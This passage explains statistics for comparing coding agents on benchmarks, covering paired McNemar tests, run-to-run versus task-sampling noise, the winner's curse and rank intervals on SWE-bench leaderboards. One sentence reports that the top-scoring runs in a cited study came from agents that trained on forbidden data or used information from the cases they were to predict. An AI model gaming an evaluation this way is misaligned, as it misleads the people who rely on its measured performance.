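Wang's explanation is that current models are trained on similar data by similar methods, so the same tasks are hard for them. The finding has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run-to-run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and task-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, while the total noise hardly changed. Systems that give nearly the same output every time also have little run-to-run noise to average away.

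### Why the ExpertCrowd-SWE leaders do not fit the pattern

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar overall scores but do well on different tasks. The correlation between their task scores is only 0.42, where 1 would mean the scores rise and fall together perfectly. On 14 of the 100 tasks, their scores differ by at least 40 points, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra ahead on six. Much of the variation in task difficulty therefore doesn't cancel out when the two models are compared on the same tasks.

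Miller's formula for the standard error of a gap shows the effect of the correlation r:

SE(gap) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)).

Half-widths follow the same rule. The two leaders have half-widths of 4.7 and 5.5 points, so with r = 0.42 the gap between them has a half-width of 5.5 points, which agrees with the published interval. If r had been 0.9, the half-width of the gap would have been 2.4 points, and a lead of 3.6 points would have been significant.

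The contrast with Wang's results is partly due to the five runs per task, which had already removed four-fifths of the run variance. With one run per task, the run-to-run part of the gap's half-width would be about 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on whether the estimate uses task results or whole-benchmark totals. The task part would be 5.0 to 5.4 points, so task-sampling noise would still be about as large as run-to-run noise or larger. Increasing the number of runs from five to unlimited would narrow the gap's half-width only from 5.5 points to between 5.0 and 5.4.

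Two versions of the same agent are more likely to fit Wang's pattern. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) compared a coding agent that was told its budget with one that received a placebo message. With 136 tasks and four runs per task, the half-width for the difference was 3.5 points. For the ExpertCrowd-SWE leaders, the half-width with 136 tasks would have been about 4.7 points, even with five runs per task.

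### A pilot with two runs

The quickest check is to run an agent twice and count the tasks on which the two runs disagree. The share of unstable tasks varies widely:

- In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, 48 of 50 tasks received the same partial-credit score in all five runs, so more runs would have added almost nothing.
- DeepSWE-preview, with the second scaffold of Bjarnason and colleagues, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times. On about 37% of tasks, then, the result changed from one attempt to another.
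- *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model five times on 32 coding test cases, having picked that model to expose variation. Sixteen of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the run variance is half the share of tasks on which two runs disagree. Suppose an evaluator runs agents A and B twice each on 100 tasks. A's runs disagree on 20 tasks and B's on 16, so the run variances are 0.10 and 0.08. The evaluator then subtracts B's average from A's on each task, and the variance of these 100 differences is 0.15.

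The averages still contain half of the run variance, (0.10 + 0.08)/2 = 0.09. Subtracting this leaves a task variance of 0.06 for the gap. The subtraction is necessary because even two identical agents would appear to differ on some tasks after two runs. When Wang skipped this step in a test on a mathematics benchmark with five runs per question, the estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

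At one run per task, the evaluator's run variance of 0.18 is three times the task variance of 0.06, so more runs will help. The standard error of the gap is 4.9 points with one run, 3.9 with two and 3.0 with six, and it cannot fall below 2.4 however many runs are added. A single run on 267 tasks would also give 3.0 points, with 267 attempts per agent instead of the 600 needed for six runs. New tasks reduce the error more per attempt than repeated runs do, even where run-to-run noise dominates. The reason to repeat runs is that new tasks are expensive or unavailable.

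Zhou and colleagues turn this trade-off into a formula for the best number of runs:

K = √((run variance/task variance) × (cost of a new task/cost of an attempt)).

They derived the formula for a single score, but it also works for the gap between two agents if an attempt means one run by each. In the example above, if a new task costs as much as 12 such attempts, the best number of attempts per task is √(3 × 12) = 6. On their LeetCode problems, the ratio of the variances was only 0.28. A second run was worthwhile only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 attempts, and five runs were ideal when it cost about 88.

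The formula needs only rough inputs, since precision changes slowly around the best value. If new problems had cost a tenth of the assumed amount, five runs would have made the interval only 9% wider than under the best design. This helps because a pilot of two or three runs estimates the variances only roughly. For someone using a public benchmark, who usually cannot add tasks, Miller recommends adding runs until the run variance divided by K is small compared with the task variance. In the example, ten runs would bring the standard error to within about 14% of its lower limit.

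## Testing whether one agent beats another, and by how much

Suppose agent A solves 52 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 48 of the same 100, with one run each. A developer choosing between them needs to know whether A would also lead on new tasks of the same kind, and whether its lead would be close to four points. Both answers depend on the pass rates and on how many tasks one agent solved and the other failed.

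### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Two agents' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. The common shortcut of calling the gap unproven whenever the intervals overlap is therefore too strict, even for agents that ran on different tasks. The intervals separate only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths. Chance rarely pushes both scores that far in opposite directions at once, so the 95% interval for the gap has a smaller half-width, equal to the square root of the sum of the two squared half-widths. On 500 tasks, two agents near 50% have half-widths of 4.4 points each. Their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 8.8 points, although a gap of 6.2 points is already significant.

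Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the p-value for the difference between the estimates is below 0.05. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives an example with intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, where the p-value for the difference is 0.03. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the p-value for the difference is below 0.05.

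Checking whether the two agents' confidence intervals overlap is even less reliable when both attempt the same tasks, because variation in task difficulty widens both intervals but largely cancels out in the difference between their scores.

### Only discordant tasks count

The results of A and B might break down like this:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 40 | 12 |
| A fails | 8 | 40 |

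The two agents got the same result on 80 of the 100 tasks, so those tasks don't affect the gap between their scores. The other 20 are discordant, meaning each was solved by only one agent. A alone solved 12 and B alone solved 8, so A leads by (12 − 8)/100, or four percentage points.

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the discordant tasks. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe it as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items. If neither agent is better, a discordant task is equally likely to go either way, so the 20 tasks are like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The exact version of the test asks how often such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8. With b for the larger count and c for the smaller,

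p = 2 × [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For 12 against 8 the p-value is 0.50. Two equally good agents would produce a split this uneven half the time, so the four-point lead is almost no evidence that A is better.

If the same proportions appeared on 1,000 tasks, with A alone solving 120 and B alone solving 80, the gap would still be four points, but the p-value would be 0.0057. The separate intervals, 48.9% to 55.1% and 44.9% to 51.1%, would still overlap. A test that ignored the pairing but was otherwise correct would also miss the difference, with a p-value of 0.07.

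The exact test is too conservative on small sets. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that, at a 5% significance level, its false-alarm rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, and that it needed noticeably more data than other versions of the test to detect a real difference. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other, which gives an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035.

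The mid-p value for the two agents is 0.38 when the split is 12 to 8 and 0.0047 when it is 120 to 80. In SciPy, `binomtest(12, 20).pvalue` gives the exact p-value for the first split, and subtracting `binom.pmf(12, 20, 0.5)` from it gives the mid-p value.

The test also sets a floor that readers can apply to published scores. Five discordant tasks all in one agent's favor give an exact p-value of 0.063, and six give 0.031. Any further discordant tasks that cancel out only weaken the evidence. A lead of fewer than six tasks from single runs can therefore never be significant on the exact test, whatever the task-level results look like. Six tasks are 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, 5.3 points on DeepSWE and 12 points on a 50-task set. (The mid-p version lowers the floor to five.)

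### How large the gap might be

A p-value does not show how large the difference is, so the evaluator also needs an interval for the gap. On each task, A's score minus B's is 1, −1 or 0. The standard error of the average difference is

SE(gap) = √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n].

Suppose that, on 100 tasks, agent A solves 12 that B fails and B solves 8 that A fails. A leads by 4 points, with a standard error of 4.5 points and a 95% interval from −4.7 to 12.7 points, so A could be well ahead of B or somewhat behind. If the counts are 120 and 80 on 1,000 tasks, the lead is still 4 points, but the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points.

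McNemar's test does not apply directly when a task's score can be a fraction, as with partial credit or averages over several runs. Instead, the evaluator can subtract one agent's score from the other's on every task and divide the standard deviation of the differences by √n, where n is the number of tasks, to get the standard error of the mean difference. Wang shows that on pass-or-fail results, this method, the bootstrap and McNemar's test give nearly the same answer unless the gap between agents is very large.

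Published results often include only the total scores. Miller urges developers to also report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. When these are missing, readers can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually about the same as the standard error of one score. This amounts to assuming that about 25% of tasks are solved by only one of the two agents when both score near 50%, and about 5% when both score near 95%. By this rule, two agents near 80% on SWE-bench Verified need to be about 3.5 points apart for the gap to be statistically significant, and two agents near 50% on 100 tasks need to be about 10 points apart.

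A paired test also requires that both agents attempted the same tasks. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes discarding a planned comparison of her own because one of the two configurations received a transformed copy of each repository, so the tasks differed even though their names matched. Different time limits, tool permissions, test versions or subsets of the benchmark cause the same problem.

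### From 11 points to between 2 and 4

Wang calculates the combined effect of pairing and of averaging over repeated runs on HumanEval's 164 problems, for typical models that score about 50%.

| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
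| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either step alone still leaves the smallest detectable gap at 8 points, but using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points with the same problems. Wang notes that Meta's Llama 3 report gave unpaired intervals of about ±7 points on a benchmark table, too wide to support many of the table's comparisons.

Averaging assumes that the attempts are independent and come from an unchanged system. It also assumes that the average success rate is what matters to the user, which is not always true. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% to 10%. But if a reliable checker can recognize a correct answer and retries take little time and money, A eventually solves everything while B stays at 50%. This is closer to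 the situation of a developer whose agent keeps trying until a trustworthy set of tests passes.

Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, where A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and B has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, too large to detect the difference. With enough answers per question, the one-point gap becomes statistically significant, but it may still be too small to matter. Jarmak advises writing down, before running the evaluation, the smallest gap that would change the decision.

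### Why a significant gap from a small set is usually too large

Suppose A would solve three percentage points more tasks than B across the wider population of tasks, and 20% of tasks are discordant, meaning only one of the two agents solves them. On average, A alone solves 11.5% of tasks and B alone solves 8.5%.

In a set of 100 tasks, about 20 will be discordant, meaning that only one of the two agents solves them. With exactly 20, the result is significant only if they split at least 15 to 5, a gap of ten points. An evaluator who measures the true gap of three points will therefore get a non-significant result, and one who gets a significant result will have measured, by chance, a gap at least about three times the true one.

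The table shows what would happen if many evaluators ran this comparison, each on a fresh set of tasks. The figures use the normal approximation, which is rough at 50 tasks. The exact test would have somewhat lower power.

| Tasks | Smallest significant gap (points) | Power | Average size of significant gaps (points) | Significant gaps that favor the wrong agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.4 | 8% | 15.1 | 10% |
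| 100 | 8.7 | 10% | 10.8 | 4% |
| 500 | 3.9 | 32% | 5.2 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 57% | 4.0 | under 0.1% |
| 2,294 | 1.8 | 90% | 3.2 | under 0.1% |

With 100 tasks, nine evaluators in ten find no significant difference. The remaining tenth report an average gap of almost 11 points, more than three times the true gap. With 1,000 tasks, more than half find a significant difference, and their average estimate is only one point too high. The individual estimates are unbiased in both cases, but counting only the significant ones exaggerates the gap.

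*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, as the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. Type S (sign) error is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. Exaggeration generally becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it falls below 10%. At 80% power, the usual target in medical research, significant estimates are only about 12% too large on average.

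Their main example is a published study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48% (p = 0.015). Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant estimate from a study of that size would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

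Card and colleagues applied this argument to language research. In their example, a new model is two points better than the old one, and the two give different results on 10% of items. With a test set of 500 items, power is about 25%, and statistically significant results overstate the gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. They also examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. On its smallest test, which had 147 items, a new model would have needed a gain of about 5.3 points for 80% power, but the gains researchers had claimed on it averaged 1.7 points.

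These calculations need a plausible value for the true gap from a source other than the result being tested. An evaluator who measures an 11-point gap and then calculates power assuming that gap is the true one will conclude that the study was large enough. Gelman and Carlin recommend using earlier research and trying several values. For coding agents, the gains that similar changes produced on larger benchmarks are a reasonable starting point.

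*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* accepts the exaggeration ratio for teaching but argues that it helps little in designing or interpreting studies. It recommends either the critical effect size, which is the smallest gap that would be significant, or an estimate corrected for the bias. The critical effect size, given in the second column of the table, provides much the same warning without requiring a guess about the true gap. If only gaps above 8.7 points can be significant and nobody expects a change of instructions to gain more than three points, any significant gain would be too large to believe.

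*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* adds that filtering by significance causes only part of the measured exaggeration. The ratio ignores signs, so a result of −5 counts as 5, which raises the average even without a filter. In the 100-task example, where the true gain is three points, the average size of all the gaps, significant or not, is 4.3 points. With signs included, the significant gaps average 10.0 points instead of 10.8, so the filter adds about seven points to the true gain.

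Jarmak reports a real case in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. When she reran both configurations three times, the lead fell to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the advantage on that task disappeared. Most of the original gap had come from an unusually low score for the trailing configuration.

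Low power can also make honest evaluators appear to contradict each other. If two evaluators independently test the three-point gain on 1,000 tasks each, there is a 49% chance that only one will find a significant difference. Even at 80% power, the chance is 32%. Comparing the two estimates and their confidence intervals would usually show that the results agree.

### Fifty-two runs of the same task

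A comparison based on only a few runs can also rank the wrong agent first. *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the September 2026 study, tested coding agents on a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The study paired each of three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times.

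The average scores of the six pairings all fell within 0.0095 of one another, which is less than the typical standard deviation between runs of a single pairing, 0.0107. The study then compared pairings that used the same model, matching every possible draw of three runs from one with every draw of three from the other. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pairings, and the upper figure is close to the 50% expected by chance. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

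The design could detect larger effects. Replacing one model with a bigger one from the same family raised the average score by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors. But if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

All of these figures come from one task, so they describe only run-to-run noise. When the study scored the same finished programs on flights from the following year, a smaller change than switching tasks, the bigger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027.

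### Reporting the best of many variants

Developers usually try several prompts or scaffolds on the same tasks, keep the one with the highest score, and report its gain over the original. Picking the highest score favors variants that were lucky on those tasks, so the reported gain is too large on average, whether or not they run a significance test.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect. The variants share some noise because they are all compared with the same original agent. If the original scored low by chance, every variant looks better. This shared noise does not affect which variant wins. In the paper's experiments, the noise specific to each variant made up roughly half of the noise variance.

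Let s be the standard deviation of the variants' true gains and e the standard deviation of the noise specific to each variant. If both are normally distributed, the best of K variants beats the average variant by

κ × √(s² + e²)

on the measured scores, where κ is about 1.03 for 4 variants and 1.77 for 16. Only a share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real.

Suppose a developer tries 16 variants whose true gains average zero, with a standard deviation of two points. If a variant and the original differ on 20% of tasks, e is about 3.2 points on 100 tasks and 1.0 point on 1,000 tasks.

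| Tasks | Measured gain of the best of 16 (points) | True gain of that variant (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The small set inflates the gain by almost five points and also leads the developer to choose a worse variant. Even if none of the 16 variants had any true gain, the best would still appear to gain 5.6 points on 100 tasks. The usual p-value doesn't account for this selection because it assumes a single comparison chosen in advance. It needs a correction when there are many comparisons.

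Hu and Tang tested the effect in loops that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep each new version that scores better on the same small set. The tasks were classifying questions and bank customers' requests, and solving school mathematics problems. The researchers measured the true accuracy of the resulting instructions on a separate set of 600 items. After the final round, the score on the small set was 13 to 20 points above the true accuracy when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above it when the set had 256. With 16 items, the measured gains from two widely used prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, were 26 and 7 points too high.

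Reusing the same items over many rounds lets luck build up, which the formula for a single choice does not cover. The tasks were simpler than repository repair, so the exact sizes may not carry over to coding agents. But the buildup does not depend on the kind of task, and a set of 16 is twice the size of Conn's eight-task set.

A high score can also come from breaking the rules. The seven highest of the 312 scores in *Identical Runs, Different Results* all came from runs that trained on forbidden data or used information from the cases they were supposed to predict. Rejecting every such run lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the averages.

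### What a fresh set of tasks corrects

The remedy is to choose the variant on one set of tasks and measure its gain on another. The winner may have been lucky on the first set, but that luck doesn't carry over to the second, so the new estimate is right on average. The original agent must also run on the new tasks, because comparing the winner's new score with the original's old one would mix the gain with any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

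Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items were enough to remove the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points. The paired standard error is similar, at 5.6 points for 64 items of which 20% are discordant. A small fresh set may therefore be too noisy to confirm a real three-point gain.

A developer with only 100 tasks might choose a variant on 50 and report its gain on the other 50. Splitting the tasks this way makes the choice less reliable and raises the standard error of the reported gain from about 4.5 points to 6.3. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses the evaluation tasks more fully. Once the search ends, the method takes a fixed shortlist of variants and a pool of tasks that the search did not use. It splits the pool many times, each time weighting the variants by their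 scores on one part and measuring the weighted result on the other, then averages over the splits. In tests with eleven open-weight models, the winner's own score could be too optimistic, and in some cases reporting it changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

The averaged result describes the procedure of choosing from the shortlist, with each variant weighted by its score. It does not estimate how well the variant the developer ships will perform. A single test of that variant on unused tasks is a simpler way to estimate this.

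The second set stays fresh only until someone uses it to make a choice. If a developer sees a disappointing result, revises the agent and retests it on the same tasks, the developer is now selecting on those tasks too. Publishing the result only when it is favorable has a similar effect, because readers again see only the lucky estimates.

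## Deciding which ranks a leaderboard supports

Leaderboard ranks are less stable than the scores they are based on. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran ten coding models eight times each on 280 chains, where a chain is a series of 20 change requests to one repository. A chain counts as solved if the final code passes every hidden test. On the first run, Claude Fable 5 solved 51.8% of the chains and ranked third. Over all eight runs, it averaged 51.5% and ranked fourth, while GLM-5.3 rose from seventh to fifth.

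### Close scores, many pairs and a lucky leader

Ranks change easily when scores are close. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) audits 254 public submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards, using the published record of which tasks each submission solved. On SWE-bench Verified, two entries share first place with 396 of 500 tasks solved, and six more are within 14 tasks of them. The median gap between adjacent entries in the top thirty is one task, or 0.2 percentage points, while the standard error of a single score at that level is about 1.8 points.

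A long leaderboard also creates many chances for false positives. Thirty agents make 435 pairs. If all thirty were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still flag up to about 22 pairs, on average, as different.

Luck also partly determines which agent ranks first, as it does when a developer picks the best-scoring of many variants. Suppose ten equally good agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and any two of them get different results on 20. On average, the winner will score 4.9 points above the group's mean and 9.7 points above the agent in last place. On a new set of tasks, there is a 90% chance that a different agent will win.

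### Correcting for many comparisons

Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm among all the comparisons to 5%. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With 435 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0001.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences an evaluator reports. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/K, and counts the k smallest p-values as significant.

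Correcting for multiple comparisons can greatly reduce the number of significant differences. Among the 435 pairs in the Verified top thirty, Liu and colleagues found 194 significant differences without a correction and 41 with Holm's. In Cuadron and Gupta's first runs, 26 of 45 pairs differed significantly before Holm's correction and 17 after it. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 38 chains that the runner-up, Claude Opus 5, did not, and Claude Opus 5 solved 21 that Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The resulting p-value of 0.036 would be significant for a single planned comparison, but it was not significant after correction for 45 comparisons.

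The right correction therefore depends on the claim. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that an evaluator who named two agents in advance can use an ordinary interval for the gap between them, but one who declares a winner has to allow for all the rivals the winner beat. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) falls between these cases. It tests its system, which ranked 12th on a snapshot of the Verified leaderboard, against 24 selected competitors, so it corrects for 24 comparisons rather than for every pair on the board. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, chooses the group of comparisons before looking at any p-values, so that an evaluator can't pick whichever group gives the most findings.

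Huang also analyzed the top ten entries on Verified, giving each of the 12 repositories equal weight and ignoring gaps below two points. Five of the 45 pairs had a clear and stable winner when considered one at a time, but none did with intervals wide enough to hold for all 45 at once. Equal weighting also changed the order. An entry that had tied for first with 79.2% fell to 76.8%, behind one that fell only from 78.8% to 78.0%.

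### Adjacent ranks on four SWE-bench leaderboards

Liu and colleagues applied the exact McNemar test to every pair of adjacent entries on four SWE-bench leaderboards: Test (the full set), Multimodal (a version whose issues include images), Verified and Lite. For Verified and Lite, the figures cover the top thirty entries.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Spread from best to worst (points) | Adjacent pairs | Significantly different |
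|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 8.8 | 29 | 0 |
| Lite | 299 | 21.1 | 29 | 0 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 18.3 | 11 | 0 |
| Test | 2,294 | 52.4 | 23 | 14 |

Lite shares only 93 tasks with Verified, so it is largely a separate test of the same question. On Verified, entries two to five places apart did not differ significantly either.

The Test leaderboard has 4.6 times as many tasks as Verified, and its entries are much further apart. If the share of discordant tasks is the same, the strength of the evidence grows in proportion to the gap between entries and to the square root of the number of tasks. The extra tasks therefore strengthen it by a factor of about 2.1. The average gap between adjacent entries is 2.3 points on Test and 0.3 points on Verified, a factor of about 7.5, so most of the contrast between the leaderboards comes from the wider range of ability on Test.

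More tasks alone would not have separated the leaders on Verified. The smallest p-value among the 29 pairs was 0.545. If Verified had 2,294 tasks and every pair split them in the same proportions as now, even that pair's p-value would stay above 0.05.

A wide range of ability would not have been enough by itself to separate adjacent entries either. Adjacent entries on Verified typically disagree on about 12% of tasks. At that rate, a gap on a 500-task set has to reach about three points to be significant, which is more than the average gap on Test. Similarly, adjacent entries on Multimodal are 1.7 points apart on average, and none of those gaps is significant with 301 tasks.

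The 24 entries on Test have scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, so many of the significant differences probably involve agents nobody would choose today. A leaderboard that keeps old entries can appear to rank agents well even when it fails to order the few a buyer is considering.

Much larger sets have the same problem when models score close together. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions across many subjects, and found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small to detect reliably. His standard, a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, is stricter than ordinary significance, but two of the gaps were 0.10 points or less, or at most about 12 questions.

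Each SWE-bench submission is a single run, so repeated runs would help somewhat. But by Wang's figures for Verified, even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of about 0.2 points, the same as the median gap between adjacent entries.

### The tasks that every leader solves

The audit traces the problem to how much the leading agents have in common. All of the top ten solve the same 285 tasks, and all fail the same 51. These 336 tasks affect every score equally, which leaves 164 that can separate any of the ten from another. The number shrinks further as the comparison narrows:

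| Entries compared | Tasks all solve | Tasks none solves | Tasks that can separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

Across all 134 submissions, there are 468 tasks that at least one agent solved and at least one other did not, so the same benchmark works well for telling an early agent from a recent one.

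Liu and colleagues also measured how much the agents' successes overlap. In a typical pair of leading agents, the stronger one solves 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solves. The figure would be 77.4% if each agent's successes were spread at random over the 500 tasks.

Two agents can solve mostly the same tasks and still differ significantly. If the stronger agent solved everything the weaker one did plus six more tasks, the difference would be significant because all six discordant tasks would favor it. But the tasks on which the leaders disagree favor neither side. The top two differ on 36 tasks, and each solves 18 of them. Adjacent entries typically disagree on about 61 tasks, split 31 to 30. Adding tasks that divide the agents this evenly would add noise as fast as evidence, and the audit estimates that separating typical neighbors would take tens of thousands of tasks like the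 present ones.

A reliability coefficient called KR-20 estimates how closely the agents' scores would correlate with their scores on a second set of similar tasks. It is 0.994 for all 134 submissions, 0.940 for the top fifty, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten. A second benchmark of the same kind would therefore reproduce the broad order well but the order of the leaders poorly.

Every agent could also fail a task because its tests are broken. The audit checked this possibility against estimates of repair time that human annotators made before any of these agents existed. Annotators expected 49% of the 285 tasks that every agent solved to take less than 15 minutes, but only 14% of the 51 that every agent failed. Difficulty therefore explains part of the pattern. Some of the 51 tasks may still be faulty, because a task can be both hard and broken, and OpenAI found many defects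 among the tasks that models often failed.

### Deleting tasks that everyone solves or fails

Deleting the 336 tasks that cannot separate the top ten may not make adjacent ranks easier to distinguish. Liu and colleagues tested a similar change by rescoring the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that can separate the top twenty. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but the number of significantly different adjacent pairs stayed at zero.

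An example shows why. Suppose agent A alone solves 22 tasks, agent B alone solves 14, and the two agree on all the others.

| | 500 tasks | 209 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead (tasks) | 8 | 8 |
| A's lead (points) | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Standard error of the lead (points) | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| McNemar p-value | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Deleting 291 tasks on which A and B agree makes each remaining task worth more points, so the lead and its standard error grow together. The evidence for the lead stays the same because A and B still split the tasks on which they disagree 22 to 14. A reader who sees only the scores may mistake the larger gap for stronger evidence.

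Three adjacent pairs swapped places in the rescoring. Each of the top twenty agents lost the same 250 successes, so their order relative to one another could not change. Each swap must therefore involve at least one lower-ranked agent, which had failed some of the deleted tasks or solved others that the top twenty could not.

Deleting easy tasks still saves money, but replacing them with harder ones can also reveal differences that the old tasks hid. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0, even though the new version had 74 tasks instead of 89. Only the larger gap is significant by Wang's rule of thumb. The top two models on version 3.0 were still only 0.6 points apart, which is less than one task is worth.

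### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the meaning of "no difference"

A reanalysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for 26 agents found much the same pattern on 89 tasks. Of the 25 pairs of adjacent agents, 24 had gaps within noise. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. Agents further apart were easier to separate, and 77% of all 325 pairs differed significantly after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

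The agents attempted each task at least five times. Treating every attempt as a separate task would have made the intervals too narrow, because an agent's attempts at the same task tended to have similar results. Consistent differences between tasks accounted for 50% to 80% of the variance in results, depending on the agent. With five attempts per task, the correct interval is therefore 1.7 to 2.0 times as wide as one that treats attempts as separate tasks.

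The reanalysis describes the remaining 23% of pairs, about 75 of them, as "statistically equivalent". This is a mistake, because a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few tasks to detect a difference.

To show that two agents are equivalent, an evaluator must first choose the largest difference that would not matter, such as 3 points. The interval for the gap must then lie entirely between −3 and 3. This usually takes more tasks than finding a moderate difference, and few small benchmarks would have enough. The 75 pairs can accurately be described as "not separated by these data."

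### Groups of entries

Strict ranks are sometimes justified. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares nine models on about 160 accounting tasks and scores each answer by the criteria it meets. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 34 of the 36 pairs of models differ significantly, and the other two pairs are adjacent in the ranking. The task set is less than a third the size of Verified, but the models' scores are further apart, and partial credit can show differences that a pass-or-fail grade would miss.

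Where adjacent entries cannot be separated, a leaderboard can publish groups instead. Liu and colleagues use a simple rule. They start at the top and compare each entry with the leader of the current group. If the p-value is below 0.05, that entry starts a new group and becomes its leader. Otherwise it joins the group. For the Verified top thirty, this gives three groups:

| Group | Tasks solved | Entries |
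|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382–396 | 8 |
| 2 | 362–378 | 12 |
| 3 | 352–359 | 10 |

The boundaries between groups are less meaningful than they look. Entries that solved 382 and 378 tasks are in different groups although no test can separate them, while entries that solved 396 and 382 share a group despite a gap of 14 tasks. This happens because A may be statistically inseparable from B, and B from C, even when A is significantly better than C.

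The groups also depend on the rule used to form them. With Holm's correction, the same thirty entries form two groups, of 19 and 11. Leaderboard maintainers who publish groups should therefore state how they formed them, whether they corrected the p-values, and that agents in the same group are not necessarily equal. The same applies to the separable groups of models on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

### Rank intervals

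A rank interval is the range of places an agent could plausibly hold. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build one by testing an agent against every other agent on the same tasks. They apply Holm's correction separately to the tests for "better" and the tests for "worse", each at 2.5%. The agent's best possible place is one plus the number of agents significantly better than it. Its worst possible place is the total number of agents minus the number significantly worse than it.

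The table applies this method to the first runs of Cuadron and Gupta, using exact McNemar p-values.

| Model | Chains solved (%) | Place | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8 | 3 | 3–9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 4 (tie) | 3–9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1 | 4 (tie) | 3–9 |
| GPT-6.1 | 48.9 | 6 | 3–9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4 | 7 | 3–10 |
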